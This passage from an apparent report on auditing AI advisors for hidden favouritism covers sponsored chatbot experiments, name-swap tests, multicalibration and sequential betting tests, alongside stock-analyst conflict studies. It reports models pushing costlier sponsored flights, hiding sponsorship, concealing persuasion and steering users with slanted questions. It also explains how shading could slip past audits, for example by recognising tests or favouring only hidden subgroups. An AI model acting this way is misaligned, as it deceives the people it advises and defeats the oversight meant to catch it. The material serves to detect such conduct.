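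The threshold test relies on assumptions about how risk is distributed. In one example, police search one group 71% of the time and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while the figures for a second group are 64% and 44%. These numbers fit search thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, but they fit equally well with 30% and 25%, which would reverse the direction of the bias. To choose between such explanations, the test assumes a particular shape for the distributions and a common pattern across departments. An auditor with one advisor and a few hundred recommendations would have much less evidence to support these assumptions.

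None of these methods shows what would have happened if the client had taken a rejected option. Random variation can provide some of that evidence. In 2013, the travel site Expedia released data on 399,342 hotel searches, including 121,545 in which it had shuffled the order of the hotels. Reimers and Waldfogel used the shuffled searches to separate a hotel's own appeal from the effect of its rank. *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (2026) argues that such estimates supply the right comparison, which is whether a platform would give a similar product from another seller the same position. A client could similarly choose at random between two bids whenever the advisor rates them almost equal. This would be reasonable for office supplies but harder to justify for a power station.

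### Swapping the names

A paired test changes only the name or owner of an option and checks whether the advisor's choice changes. Unlike the earlier tests, it keeps price, quality and the rest of the description the same, but it needs access to the advisor because the auditor has to submit each question again.

Song and colleagues swapped the website labels on search results while keeping the titles and content the same. For every model and in all three domains they tested, agents chose the same content more often when it carried a preferred website's label.

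Comparing one answer to a question with one answer to an altered version of it proves little, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore collect many answers to both versions. They measure how similar the answers to the original question are to each other and to the answers to the altered one. Then they repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups, redo the calculation, and count how often the difference is as large as the real one. If it rarely is, the change in the question probably affected the answers.

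That procedure detects any change in meaning, so it can flag a harmless change in wording unrelated to favouritism. For recommendations, an auditor can count choices instead. Suppose the auditor takes 200 logged decisions between the company and a rival and submits each one twice, first with the original names and then with the names exchanged. In 186 cases the advisor picks the same bid both times. In 12 cases it picks whichever bid carries the company's name, and in 2 cases whichever carries the rival's. If these differences were due to random variation, the last two counts would be equal on average, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time.

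Even a clear result doesn't prove that the advisor is wrong to use the name, because a supplier's name can carry information about reliability that isn't in the bid. The auditor can repeat the swap with other suppliers that have similar reputations to see whether the company's name has an unusually large effect.

The test can also miss a tilt if the advisor recognises the company from the rest of the bid, as language models often did with anonymised companies in the stock-news study described earlier. The same can happen if the advisor notices that a well-known firm's name doesn't match the product described and infers that someone is testing it.

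The auditor also needs the version of the model that gave the original advice. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. An auditor who runs a swap test on today's model may therefore learn little about last year's recommendations.

### Sponsored recommendations in chatbots

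Chatbots that carry advertising provide the most direct evidence of how AI advisors handle a conflict of interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as booking assistants for a travel company. The instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines, chosen at random, that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored option and one at about half the price.

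Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. These models followed a suggestion from the travel company, so the results don't show that they would favour an airline unprompted.

A bias this large is easy to find in an advisor's records. If an honest advisor picked the more expensive flight by mistake 5% of the time, an auditor could flag any advisor that picked it at least three times in ten bookings. This would catch an advisor that picked it half the time in about 95% of audits, and would wrongly flag an honest one in about 1%. The auditor wouldn't need to see outcomes, because the cheaper flight was plainly better for most users. Subtle sabotage would involve options that are much harder to compare.

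The tilt also depended on the user. Models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background, and 48.6% of the time to disadvantaged users. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 62 percentage points. A target context can therefore be a group of clients instead of a set of topics.

In another experiment, users asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops in the models' replies, so an auditor who only checked facts would find nothing wrong. But when the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. An auditor who treated non-disclosure as a sign of biased recommendations would rank the models inaccurately, because Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship in this experiment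 but was among the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight in the first.

Wu and colleagues' choice model separates a general tilt from responses to the user's and the company's interests:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price / user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the baseline tilt, β measures concern for the flight's cost to the user, and γ measures concern for the company's earnings. Most models had a moderate or high baseline and adjusted for the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. An advisor can therefore favour sponsors in general without favouring those that pay the highest commission.

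Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. With GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

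Maier and colleagues also report that their baseline of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 closely matches the original 0.86. This agreement is doubtful because their figure is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, while the original study's baselines all lie between 0 and 1 and appear to be probabilities. The broader finding doesn't depend on this comparison.

Adding an instruction to the user's message to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one reduced sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the ten open models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. The table may not account for most of this drop, because a different instruction, to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship, reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5% without a table.

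The replication also shows that an audit's result can depend heavily on how the advice is classified. Maier and colleagues used AI models as judges to decide which flight each reply recommended. On the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. An early version of their software cut the judge's answers short and produced a rate of 4.7%. An auditor of written advice should have people check a sample of the classifications before estimating any tilt.

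### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether sponsored advice changes what people choose. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 people picked an ebook from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

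The last column of the table combines whether people noticed any bias and whether they could say which books the system had promoted. People who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
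| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuasion was less effective when the chatbot hid it, but it still led to about twice the rate expected by chance. Only 14.6% of people in the hidden-persuasion group reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly without labels. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

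An auditor with the list of sponsored books would do much better than the participants. Detecting a rate of 40.7% against a benchmark of 20% takes only about 35 independent choices. The benchmark is reliable because the sponsorship was random, but real sponsors may sell better or worse products than their rivals, so the auditor would need a choice model to work out what an honest advisor would recommend.

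A test of whether clients were happy with the advice would have missed the persuasion, which tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

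### Influence through the questions asked

An advisor can also steer a decision by choosing what to ask the client before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) isolated this effect with simulated shoppers. One model asked the shopper a question about preferences. A separate recommender then saw the products, the question and the answer, but not which product was sponsored.

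In one example, two pairs of headphones have equally good battery life. Product B is more comfortable, while product A is better on another feature. If B is the sponsor's product, the model can generate the question "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both shoppers in the table truthfully answer "wearing comfort", because the question leaves out the feature on which A is better.

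| Shopper | Weight on A's best feature | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

The recommender chooses B for both shoppers, which is right for the second and wrong for the first. The products, the conversation and the recommendation are identical in both cases, so no analysis of this record could show which shopper got bad advice. Li could tell only because the experiment fixed the shoppers' preferences in advance.

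Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. When Li instructed the questioner to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 shoppers were worse off than with a neutral question, and none were better off. A milder instruction said that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to remain helpful, and it changed no choices. The cases all followed one simple template, so the experiment shows that this form of influence is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

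Another AI model judged 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It rated all 20 final recommendations as consistent with the visible evidence, since the recommender had responded sensibly to what it was told. When the judge assessed the questions instead, it found that they missed the main trade-off between the products in all 20 conversations.

The client should store the whole conversation, because a log of final recommendations would not include the advisor's questions. The auditor can then count how often the advisor asks about the company's strengths but not a rival's, and compare this with how it treats other suppliers. A log of final recommendations could also miss a rival that the advisor left off the list, though an auditor could look for missing options by searching the market independently.

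## Searching when the target is unknown

An auditor with no particular suspicion has to compare many contexts, such as every company, client and topic in the record, and some will look bad by chance. Correcting for this requires more records. A thorough search can also require more computation than anyone has.

### The cost of testing many contexts

If an auditor tests 1,000 contexts at the usual 5% level, about 50 will fail even if the advisor is honest. The same problem arises with fewer contexts. Suppose an honest advisor's 20,000 forecasts cover 25 companies, with 800 forecasts each. The largest average error for any one company will typically be about 4 points, almost as much as the 5 points of shading in the running example.

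*ProbabilityBench* (2026) shows this effect in simulated peer-review and lending data, where the researchers knew the true probability of every outcome. They estimated calibration error across about 50 overlapping groups. Even the true probabilities, whose real error is zero, had a positive estimated error at every sample size they tried.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 contexts, the auditor tests each one at the 0.005% level. The chance that at least one honest context fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%. The threshold for each context rises from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. The shading in the running example produces an average gap of 2.83 standard errors, so the power to detect it falls from 81% to 11%.

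With the higher threshold, the sample-size formula gives (4.06 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 2,400 target forecasts for 80% power, which is three years of records instead of one.

| Contexts tested | Threshold (standard errors) | Power with 800 target forecasts | Target forecasts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 81% | 785 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 51% | 1,330 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 26% | 1,870 |
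| 1,000 | 4.06 | 11% | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 4% | 2,920 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 0.4% | 3,960 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of contexts adds a little over 500 forecasts to the number needed. This is because the chance of a gap of *z* standard errors falls roughly as exp(−*z*²/2), so the square of the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of contexts. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a conference tutorial by Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), gives a similar rule for training a forecaster to pass a collection of tests. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by the square of the tolerated error.

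### Imprecise and missing labels

A poor label can hinder detection more than the correction for searching many contexts does, because it mixes honest forecasts with the shaded ones. When only a third of a context's forecasts are shaded, this dilution hinders detection about as much as searching 1,000 contexts instead of one.

Suppose the log records each question's industry but not the company, and a fifth of the industry's forecasts are shaded. Even an auditor who already suspects the right industry needs about 3,900 target forecasts. With company labels, an auditor who has no suspect and searches 1,000 contexts needs only 2,400. Searching 2,000 contexts instead would raise that number by only about 160. So it is usually worth adding any plausible target to the search and keeping detailed fields in the log.

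Searching more contexts can't make up for a field missing from the log. If the advisor favours the company only when one particular official asks, and the log doesn't record who asked, the biased forecasts will be mixed with honest ones in every context the auditor can define.

### Combinations of features

Testing one feature at a time can miss bias completely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, so it rejects every black woman and every white man. If race and gender are evenly and independently distributed, it still accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, and testing race and gender separately shows no bias.

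An advisor's shading could follow the same pattern. For one ministry, it might raise its forecasts about the company by 5 points and lower those about a rival by 5. For a second ministry, it might do the reverse. If the four groups are the same size, the errors average zero for each company and each ministry, and the shading shows only when forecasts are grouped by company and ministry together.

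A rule that combines yes-or-no features can require, exclude or ignore each one, so 50 features allow 3⁵⁰ rules, or about 7 × 10²³. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would require about 12,900 target forecasts, only 16 times as many as a single test. But a computer that checked a billion rules a second would take about 23 million years. Kearns and colleagues also say that such a search needs relatively few records but a lot of computation. They note that *d* protected features define 2ᵈ groups, but that an auditor can estimate all their averages from a number of records that grows only in proportion to *d*.

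The auditor also can't count every possible set of questions as a context, because one such set is the questions the advisor got wrong. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, in which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, considers an auditor who finds a badly predicted group after the outcomes are known, when its members may simply have been lucky. The paper proposes counting only groups that a computation of limited complexity could have picked out from the information available beforehand.

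### Searching one part of the record and testing another

When there are too many combinations to list, the auditor can train a model to look for the target. The danger is that the model will learn the luck in the record and mistake it for bias. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, avoid this by using separate records for the search and the test. Applied to forecasts that might be too high, their method works as follows:

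1. Split the record into a search part and a test part. Keep forecasts that depend on the same event together, so that the same luck can't appear in both.
2. Train several models on the search part to predict the forecast error from the context.
3. Use each model to rank the forecasts in the test part, starting with those it considers most exaggerated.
4. Go down each ranking, adding up the actual errors and giving more weight to forecasts the model considers worse. Note the highest total reached in any ranking.
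5. Simulate an honest advisor by replacing each outcome with a random one that happens with the probability the advisor stated. Repeat step 4 on thousands of such simulations, and flag the advisor if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

If the advisor has shaded a group of forecasts and a model has learned to recognise that group, the model will rank those forecasts near the top. The running total will climb steeply through them and then level off, and the position of its peak indicates the group's size. With independent outcomes, the false-positive rate stays at or below 5% however few records there are. The simulation can also replace the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list of contexts. Bonferroni is too strict when contexts overlap, because the same lucky outcomes affect several of them.

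Feng and colleagues showed that power falls only logarithmically as more candidate models are added, so it makes sense to try several kinds. They recommend using just enough records for the models to find the pattern and keeping the rest for the test. When they audited a model that predicts patients' risk of death, their procedure had more than twice the power of existing methods.

The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores small honest errors, but this makes subtle shading much harder to detect. If the auditor tolerates errors of up to 3 points, only 2 of the 5 points of shading count as evidence, and a test of a known target would need about 4,900 forecasts instead of 785.

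Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, uses a similar split to check insurance prices. He explains that an auditor who tests a list of conditions together will miss some faults if the list is short and lose statistical power if it is long. He therefore uses boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before, to combine the suspicious patterns into a single condition. He then tests that condition once on new data.

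Splitting the record can have less power than a Bonferroni correction. Suppose the auditor has 2,400 forecasts about the target company, which is one of 1,000 unrelated contexts of the same size. Bonferroni then has 80% power. If the auditor instead searches half the record and tests only the most suspicious context on the other half, the search will choose the company only about half the time, so the overall power is a little under 50%. Splitting is worthwhile when the target might be a combination that nobody would have listed in advance.

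### Multicalibration and the limits of computation

A standard way to make forecasts multicalibrated is to repeat such a search many times. The algorithm in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* looks for a group and a forecast level where the average error is too large, corrects those forecasts, and continues until it finds no more errors that large. The number of records it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but its simplest version checks the groups one by one.

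Multicalibration also takes more data than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, learning forecasts with a multicalibration error of ε takes about 1/ε³ records, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, so halving the error takes eight times as many records instead of four. These rates apply to building a forecaster, but an auditor only has to check one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that checking takes about 1/ε² records if the forecaster uses a fixed number of probability levels.

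The search may still take too long. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a rich family of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learning algorithm looks for the rule in a family that best predicts some labels, without assuming that any rule predicts them perfectly. The weak version only has to predict somewhat better than a coin toss whenever some rule in the family does.

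Suppose an advisor recommends going ahead in half of all decisions, but in 55% of a hidden group that makes up 4% of the total. A rule that predicts "go ahead" inside the group and "don't" outside it is correct about 50.4% of the time. Finding the group therefore amounts to finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance. Kearns and colleagues showed that a fast method for either task would give a fast method for the other. Their proof covers differences in acceptance rates and false-positive rates. The multicalibration paper proves a similar equivalence for learning calibrated forecasts.

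Agnostic learning is hard even for simple rules. If standard assumptions in complexity theory hold, no fast method works in every case for combinations of yes-or-no features, or for threshold rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) finds that threshold rules remain hard to learn even when the features follow a bell curve.

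That result assumes that "learning with errors" is hard. This is the problem of telling slightly inaccurate equations that share a secret solution from random numbers, and much of modern cryptography depends on its difficulty. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, uses strong versions of the same assumption to show that rules depending on only a few features can be hard to learn, even when some rule fits every label perfectly. The known method tries every possible set of features, and under those assumptions no method can be dramatically faster in general. A computer can check all 166 million ways to choose three features from 1,000, but there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose six.

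These results describe the worst case as records and features grow, so they don't show that any particular log is impossible to search. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a real dataset with 18 protected features, and it worked well enough to train fairer classifiers. If an advisor favoured one company, the target would also usually be easy to find, because most questions that affect the company mention it.

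Okoroafor also found that, for some families of groups, estimating a forecaster's multicalibration error is NP-hard even though a computer can quickly find the group that best fits any set of labels. NP-hard means that a fast method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. The estimate is hard because forecasts for a group may be too high at some levels and too low at others. Okoroafor's method tries every combination of directions, which takes 2ᵐ searches for *m* forecast levels. This matters less for sabotage, because an advisor that shades its forecasts towards the company's interests usually errs in one direction. The auditor then needs only two searches, one for forecasts that are too high and one for those that are too low.

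The search depends on computing power, so an auditor may gain more from adding it than from examining the model's internal workings more closely. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit 1,650 classifiers. Data and computing power mattered more than access to a classifier's internal workings for estimating the gap between its average predictions for two groups. Access mattered more for detecting developers who reported false outputs. The auditors in these experiments already knew which two groups to compare, so the results don't show how the relative importance of data, computing power and access would change if they had to search for the target.

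### Monitoring the advisor as outcomes arrive

An auditor who tests the record every month will want to stop as soon as the evidence looks strong. With an ordinary 5% test, twelve monthly checks will flag about 20% of honest advisors at some point in the year. If the auditor keeps checking forever, the test will eventually flag every honest advisor.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) solve this problem in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* by treating the audit as a gambling game. They designed the method to compare a model's outputs for two groups of people, but it also works on forecast errors. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each outcome at the odds implied by the advisor's forecast. If the forecasts are right, the bets are fair and the auditor cannot win on average. If the wealth grows a lot, the forecasts are probably wrong.

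Suppose the auditor suspects that forecasts about the company are too high. After each outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0, the auditor multiplies the wealth by:

1 + λ(*f* − *y*)

Here *f* is the forecast and λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must choose before seeing the outcome. With a forecast of 55% and λ = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.11 if the event doesn't happen and 0.91 if it does. The first five records might go like this:

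| Record | Did the event happen? | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.11 | 1.110 |
| 2 | No | 1.11 | 1.232 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.91 | 1.121 |
| 4 | No | 1.11 | 1.245 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.91 | 1.133 |

If the events really have a 55% chance, the average multiplier is 0.55 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 1.11 = 1, so the game is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth in a fair game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check after every record, flag the advisor if the wealth reaches 20, and still flag at most 5% of honest advisors.

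If the true chance is 50%, the wealth typically grows by about 0.5% per record and takes about 600 records to reach 20. Half the time it reaches 20 within about 460 records, or seven months in the running example. By 800 records the test has caught the advisor about 77% of the time. A single one-sided test at the end of the year would have 88% power, so the auditor gives up some power but often finds out sooner.

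How fast the wealth grows depends on the size of the bet, λ. A λ of 0.2 is close to ideal for 5 points of shading, but with a λ of 0.4 the wealth would barely grow, because the losses would almost cancel the gains. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust λ automatically as results come in. Their upper limit on the average time to detect a difference Δ is proportional to log(1/(Δ²α))/Δ², so halving Δ slightly more than quadruples the limit.

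One study compared betting with two ways of repeating an ordinary test, using data on loans, incomes and health insurance. Testing each new batch at the same significance level produced far too many false alarms. Halving the level after each batch usually prevented this but generally took longer than betting to detect an unfair model.

When one event settles several questions, the auditor should average the errors on those questions and make a single bet on the average, because separate bets would count the same chance outcome several times.

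An advisor may also start shading only after a long honest period. By then, an auditor who has been betting against it will have lost most of the stake. After 800 honest records with λ = 0.2, the wealth will typically have fallen to about 0.02, and the auditor will need nearly 1,400 shaded records to raise it to 20. If the auditor keeps half the stake in reserve until the start of the second year, the number needed falls to about 730.

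The auditor can spread the stake across contexts in the same way. With 1,000 contexts, each gets a thousandth of the stake, so the company's share must grow 20,000-fold for the total to reach 20. That takes about 1,970 records instead of 600. The number of records needed again grows with the logarithm of the number of contexts.

### Choosing which records to check

Judging the advice can take the most work in an audit, for instance when a specialist has to read every report. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting method to auditors who use each result to decide what to check next. Auditors can change suspects after every record, provided they place each bet before they know its result. They can therefore search and test on the same records instead of splitting them into two sets.

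Their method tests two hypotheses together. The first is that the system performs acceptably on every group above a minimum size, and rejecting it means the auditor has found a fault. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually find a faulty group, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can provide useful evidence about the second hypothesis until the auditor has made a preset number of checks.

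A test of the auditing program used an AI system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditing program wasn't given the categories, but it learned to focus on the ones with low accuracy.

In some of their experiments, as few as 20 checks were enough, but the faults were much larger than subtle shading. On the clinical notes, their threshold for acceptable accuracy was 83%, and accuracy in one category was 58%. An auditor who bet only on that category could increase the wealth by about 19% per check and reach 20 after about 17 checks. With 5 points of shading, the wealth grows by only 0.5% per record, even when the auditor knows the target.

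A system can also pass because the search was poor. In the experiments with simulated faults, auditors who fixed their plan in advance often missed the faulty group, and the test then frequently passed the system. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could misread such a pass as proof that the system is reliable. They counted a group as faulty only if it made up at least 5% of cases, so the company's questions in the running example, at 4%, would not have counted.

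## What audits of stock analysts found

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages or investment banks and publish earnings forecasts and stock ratings for investors. Their employers sometimes have an obvious reason to want this advice tilted towards a particular company. Economists who audited the large record of past advice found a clear tilt in the ratings, but much less evidence of one in short-term earnings forecasts.

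### The incentive to please companies

Investment banks earn fees by underwriting share offerings, which means organising the sale of a company's new shares to investors. They also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. A company that is about to raise money wants favourable coverage, so a bank may lose a client if its analyst criticises the company.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, report that analysts who helped attract underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not. In surveys of executives taking their companies public, about 75% said the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing an underwriter. In 1992, the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Morgan Stanley memo that set out a policy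 for the whole firm, including its analysts: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Analysts also had a reason to be accurate. Their pay depended partly on an annual poll in which more than 750 money managers and institutions ranked them on criteria that included stock picking and earnings estimates. An analyst who exaggerated about every company would have ranked poorly without helping the bank much. It made more sense to exaggerate only about clients, and only in ways investors would find hard to check.

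### Buy ratings on newly listed companies

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 or 1991. They searched First Call, a service that distributed brokerage research to professional investors, for new "buy" ratings issued within a year of each company's offering. They found 214. Lead underwriters, the banks in charge of the offerings, issued 112 of them, and other banks issued the remaining 102.

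The table shows how the shares performed relative to companies of similar size. Differences of more than about 2 standard errors are significant at the 5% level.

| Period | Underwriters' buys | Other banks' buys | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% | 2.36 |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% | 1.55 |
| From the rating to 3 months later | +3.6% | +12.5% | 2.43 |
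| From the rating to 12 months later | −5.3% | +13.1% | 2.29 |

The shares that underwriters recommended did worse than those that other banks recommended. The underwriters had investigated each company before selling its shares, so if that knowledge had guided their ratings, their recommendations should have done better.

A lack of skill doesn't explain the result either. Michaely and Womack compared each bank's ratings of its own offerings with its ratings of other banks' offerings. For 12 of the 14 main banks, the shares it rated did better when another bank had underwritten them. If each bank had been equally likely to do better on either kind, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

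The timing also suggests favouritism. Underwriters tended to issue buy ratings after the price had fallen, when a client would most want support. They issued none of the three "sell" ratings in the sample. Investors seem to have trusted the underwriters' advice somewhat less, since prices rose less after it came out than after other analysts' advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

These results are less certain than the size of the gap suggests. The standard error on the 12-month difference is about 8 percentage points, so a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least about 22 points. The calculation also assumes that the returns are independent, which they may not be, because all the companies went public within the same two years and some received more than one rating. If this dependence raised the variance by 40% (a design effect of 1.4), the 12-month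 difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Controlling for company size, timing and industry reduced the gap to 15.5 points, which was only just significant.

Michaely and Womack also report a larger gap in two-year returns measured from the offering price. Companies with buy ratings only from their underwriters returned 18.1% less than similar-sized companies, while those with buy ratings only from other banks returned 45.0% more. Part of this gap opened before anyone could have followed the advice, because the ratings came after the offering and other banks' analysts tended to recommend shares that had already risen.

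### Ratings, growth forecasts and earnings forecasts

A share price reflects much more than one analyst's opinion, so it is a noisy way to judge a rating. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, avoided much of that noise by comparing analysts with each other. They studied 2,400 offerings of additional shares by listed companies between 1989 and 1994.

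For each offering with suitable data, they took the last forecast or rating that the lead underwriter's analyst published before the offering. They matched it with one for the same company from an unaffiliated analyst, whose bank had not underwritten the company's shares. The two had to appear within 60 days of each other, or within a year for long-term growth forecasts, which analysts issue less often. Because both analysts judged the same company, its quality could not explain an average difference between them.

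| Type of advice | Pairs | Underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst | One-sided p-value for the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 775 | 7.04% | 7.09% | 0.63 |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 745 | 9.88% | 9.80% | 0.24 |
| Long-term annual earnings growth | 467 | 21.29% | 20.73% | 0.10 |
| Rating, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 | 0.0001 |

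The underwriters' analysts gave 47% of the companies a "strong buy", compared with 37% for unaffiliated analysts. 20% of their ratings were "hold" or worse, compared with 39%. Their growth forecasts were also slightly higher. The difference in averages was only marginally significant, but a rank-based test found clearer evidence (p = 0.005). Their earnings forecasts were about the same as the other analysts'.

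Matching made the tilt in ratings easy to detect. With the variation in these data, about 92 pairs would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. The difference in growth forecasts was much smaller relative to the noise, so the same chance of detecting it would have required roughly 2,300 pairs.

One explanation is that analysts exaggerated where investors were least able to check. A company announces its earnings every year, so investors soon find out whether an annual forecast was too high. A five-year growth forecast takes five years to check. A rating is even harder to check because it often doesn't specify how much the share should rise or by when.

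Lin and McNichols point out that the companies' choice of banks could produce the same pattern. If a company hires the bank whose analyst thinks most highly of its long-term prospects, that analyst will rate it higher than other analysts do without exaggerating. The timing of the ratings doesn't show which explanation is right. The gap between the two groups was 0.20 rating points about three years before an offering, 0.52 in the six months before it, and 0.21 about three years after it. Analysts trying to win business would be most generous around the offering, but companies would also choose a bank when its analyst's opinion of them was unusually high.

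Investors' reaction to "hold" ratings is better evidence of strategy. In the year after an offering, the three-day return around a "hold" was 2.2 percentage points lower when the rating came from the underwriter's analyst than when it came from an unaffiliated analyst. Investors apparently took the underwriter's "hold" to mean "sell". They reacted no less favourably to its "buy" and "strong buy" ratings than to those of unaffiliated analysts, though they should have discounted these too if the underwriter's analysts were just too optimistic about everything. Lin and McNichols concluded that these analysts avoided "sell" ratings to keep clients happy.

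The meaning of an AI advisor's words could shift in the same way. If "acceptable" means "adequate" for most suppliers but "poor" for one favoured company, an auditor couldn't detect the difference by counting the word across the log. The auditor would have to compare how the company and its rivals turned out after receiving the same grade.

Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in later returns between the two groups' ratings. Their first-year sample contained 11,831 ratings, and the standard errors on the differences for "strong buy" and "buy" ratings were under 2 percentage points. A gap as large as the 18 points in Michaely and Womack's study would have been obvious.

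The two studies may disagree because one covered newly listed companies and the other covered established ones, which investors know more about. They also measured returns differently. Michaely and Womack followed each share for a fixed period, while Lin and McNichols stopped when the analyst changed the rating, stopped covering the company or left the bank. An analyst who says "buy" in January and "sell" in March looks much worse under the fixed-period method. An AI advisor's record should therefore include when it withdraws or changes its advice, and the auditor should decide how to treat withdrawn advice before looking at the results.

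Evidence from Europe suggests that analysts' earnings forecasts sometimes favor companies their banks have underwritten. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* found that analysts were significantly more optimistic about these companies in both their forecasts and their ratings, and that no single country accounted for the result. But the study compared the analysts' advice on these companies with their advice on other companies. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of two analysts covering the same company, because newly underwritten companies may be harder to forecast.

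### Speaking in two tongues

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared analysts' ratings with their earnings forecasts to investigate motive. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should give it a high rating and a high earnings forecast. An analyst who wants to encourage small investors to buy needs only the high rating, because small investors tend to take ratings literally while professionals pay more attention to forecasts. They found that affiliated analysts tended to inflate ratings but not forecasts, which is hard to explain by sincere optimism alone.

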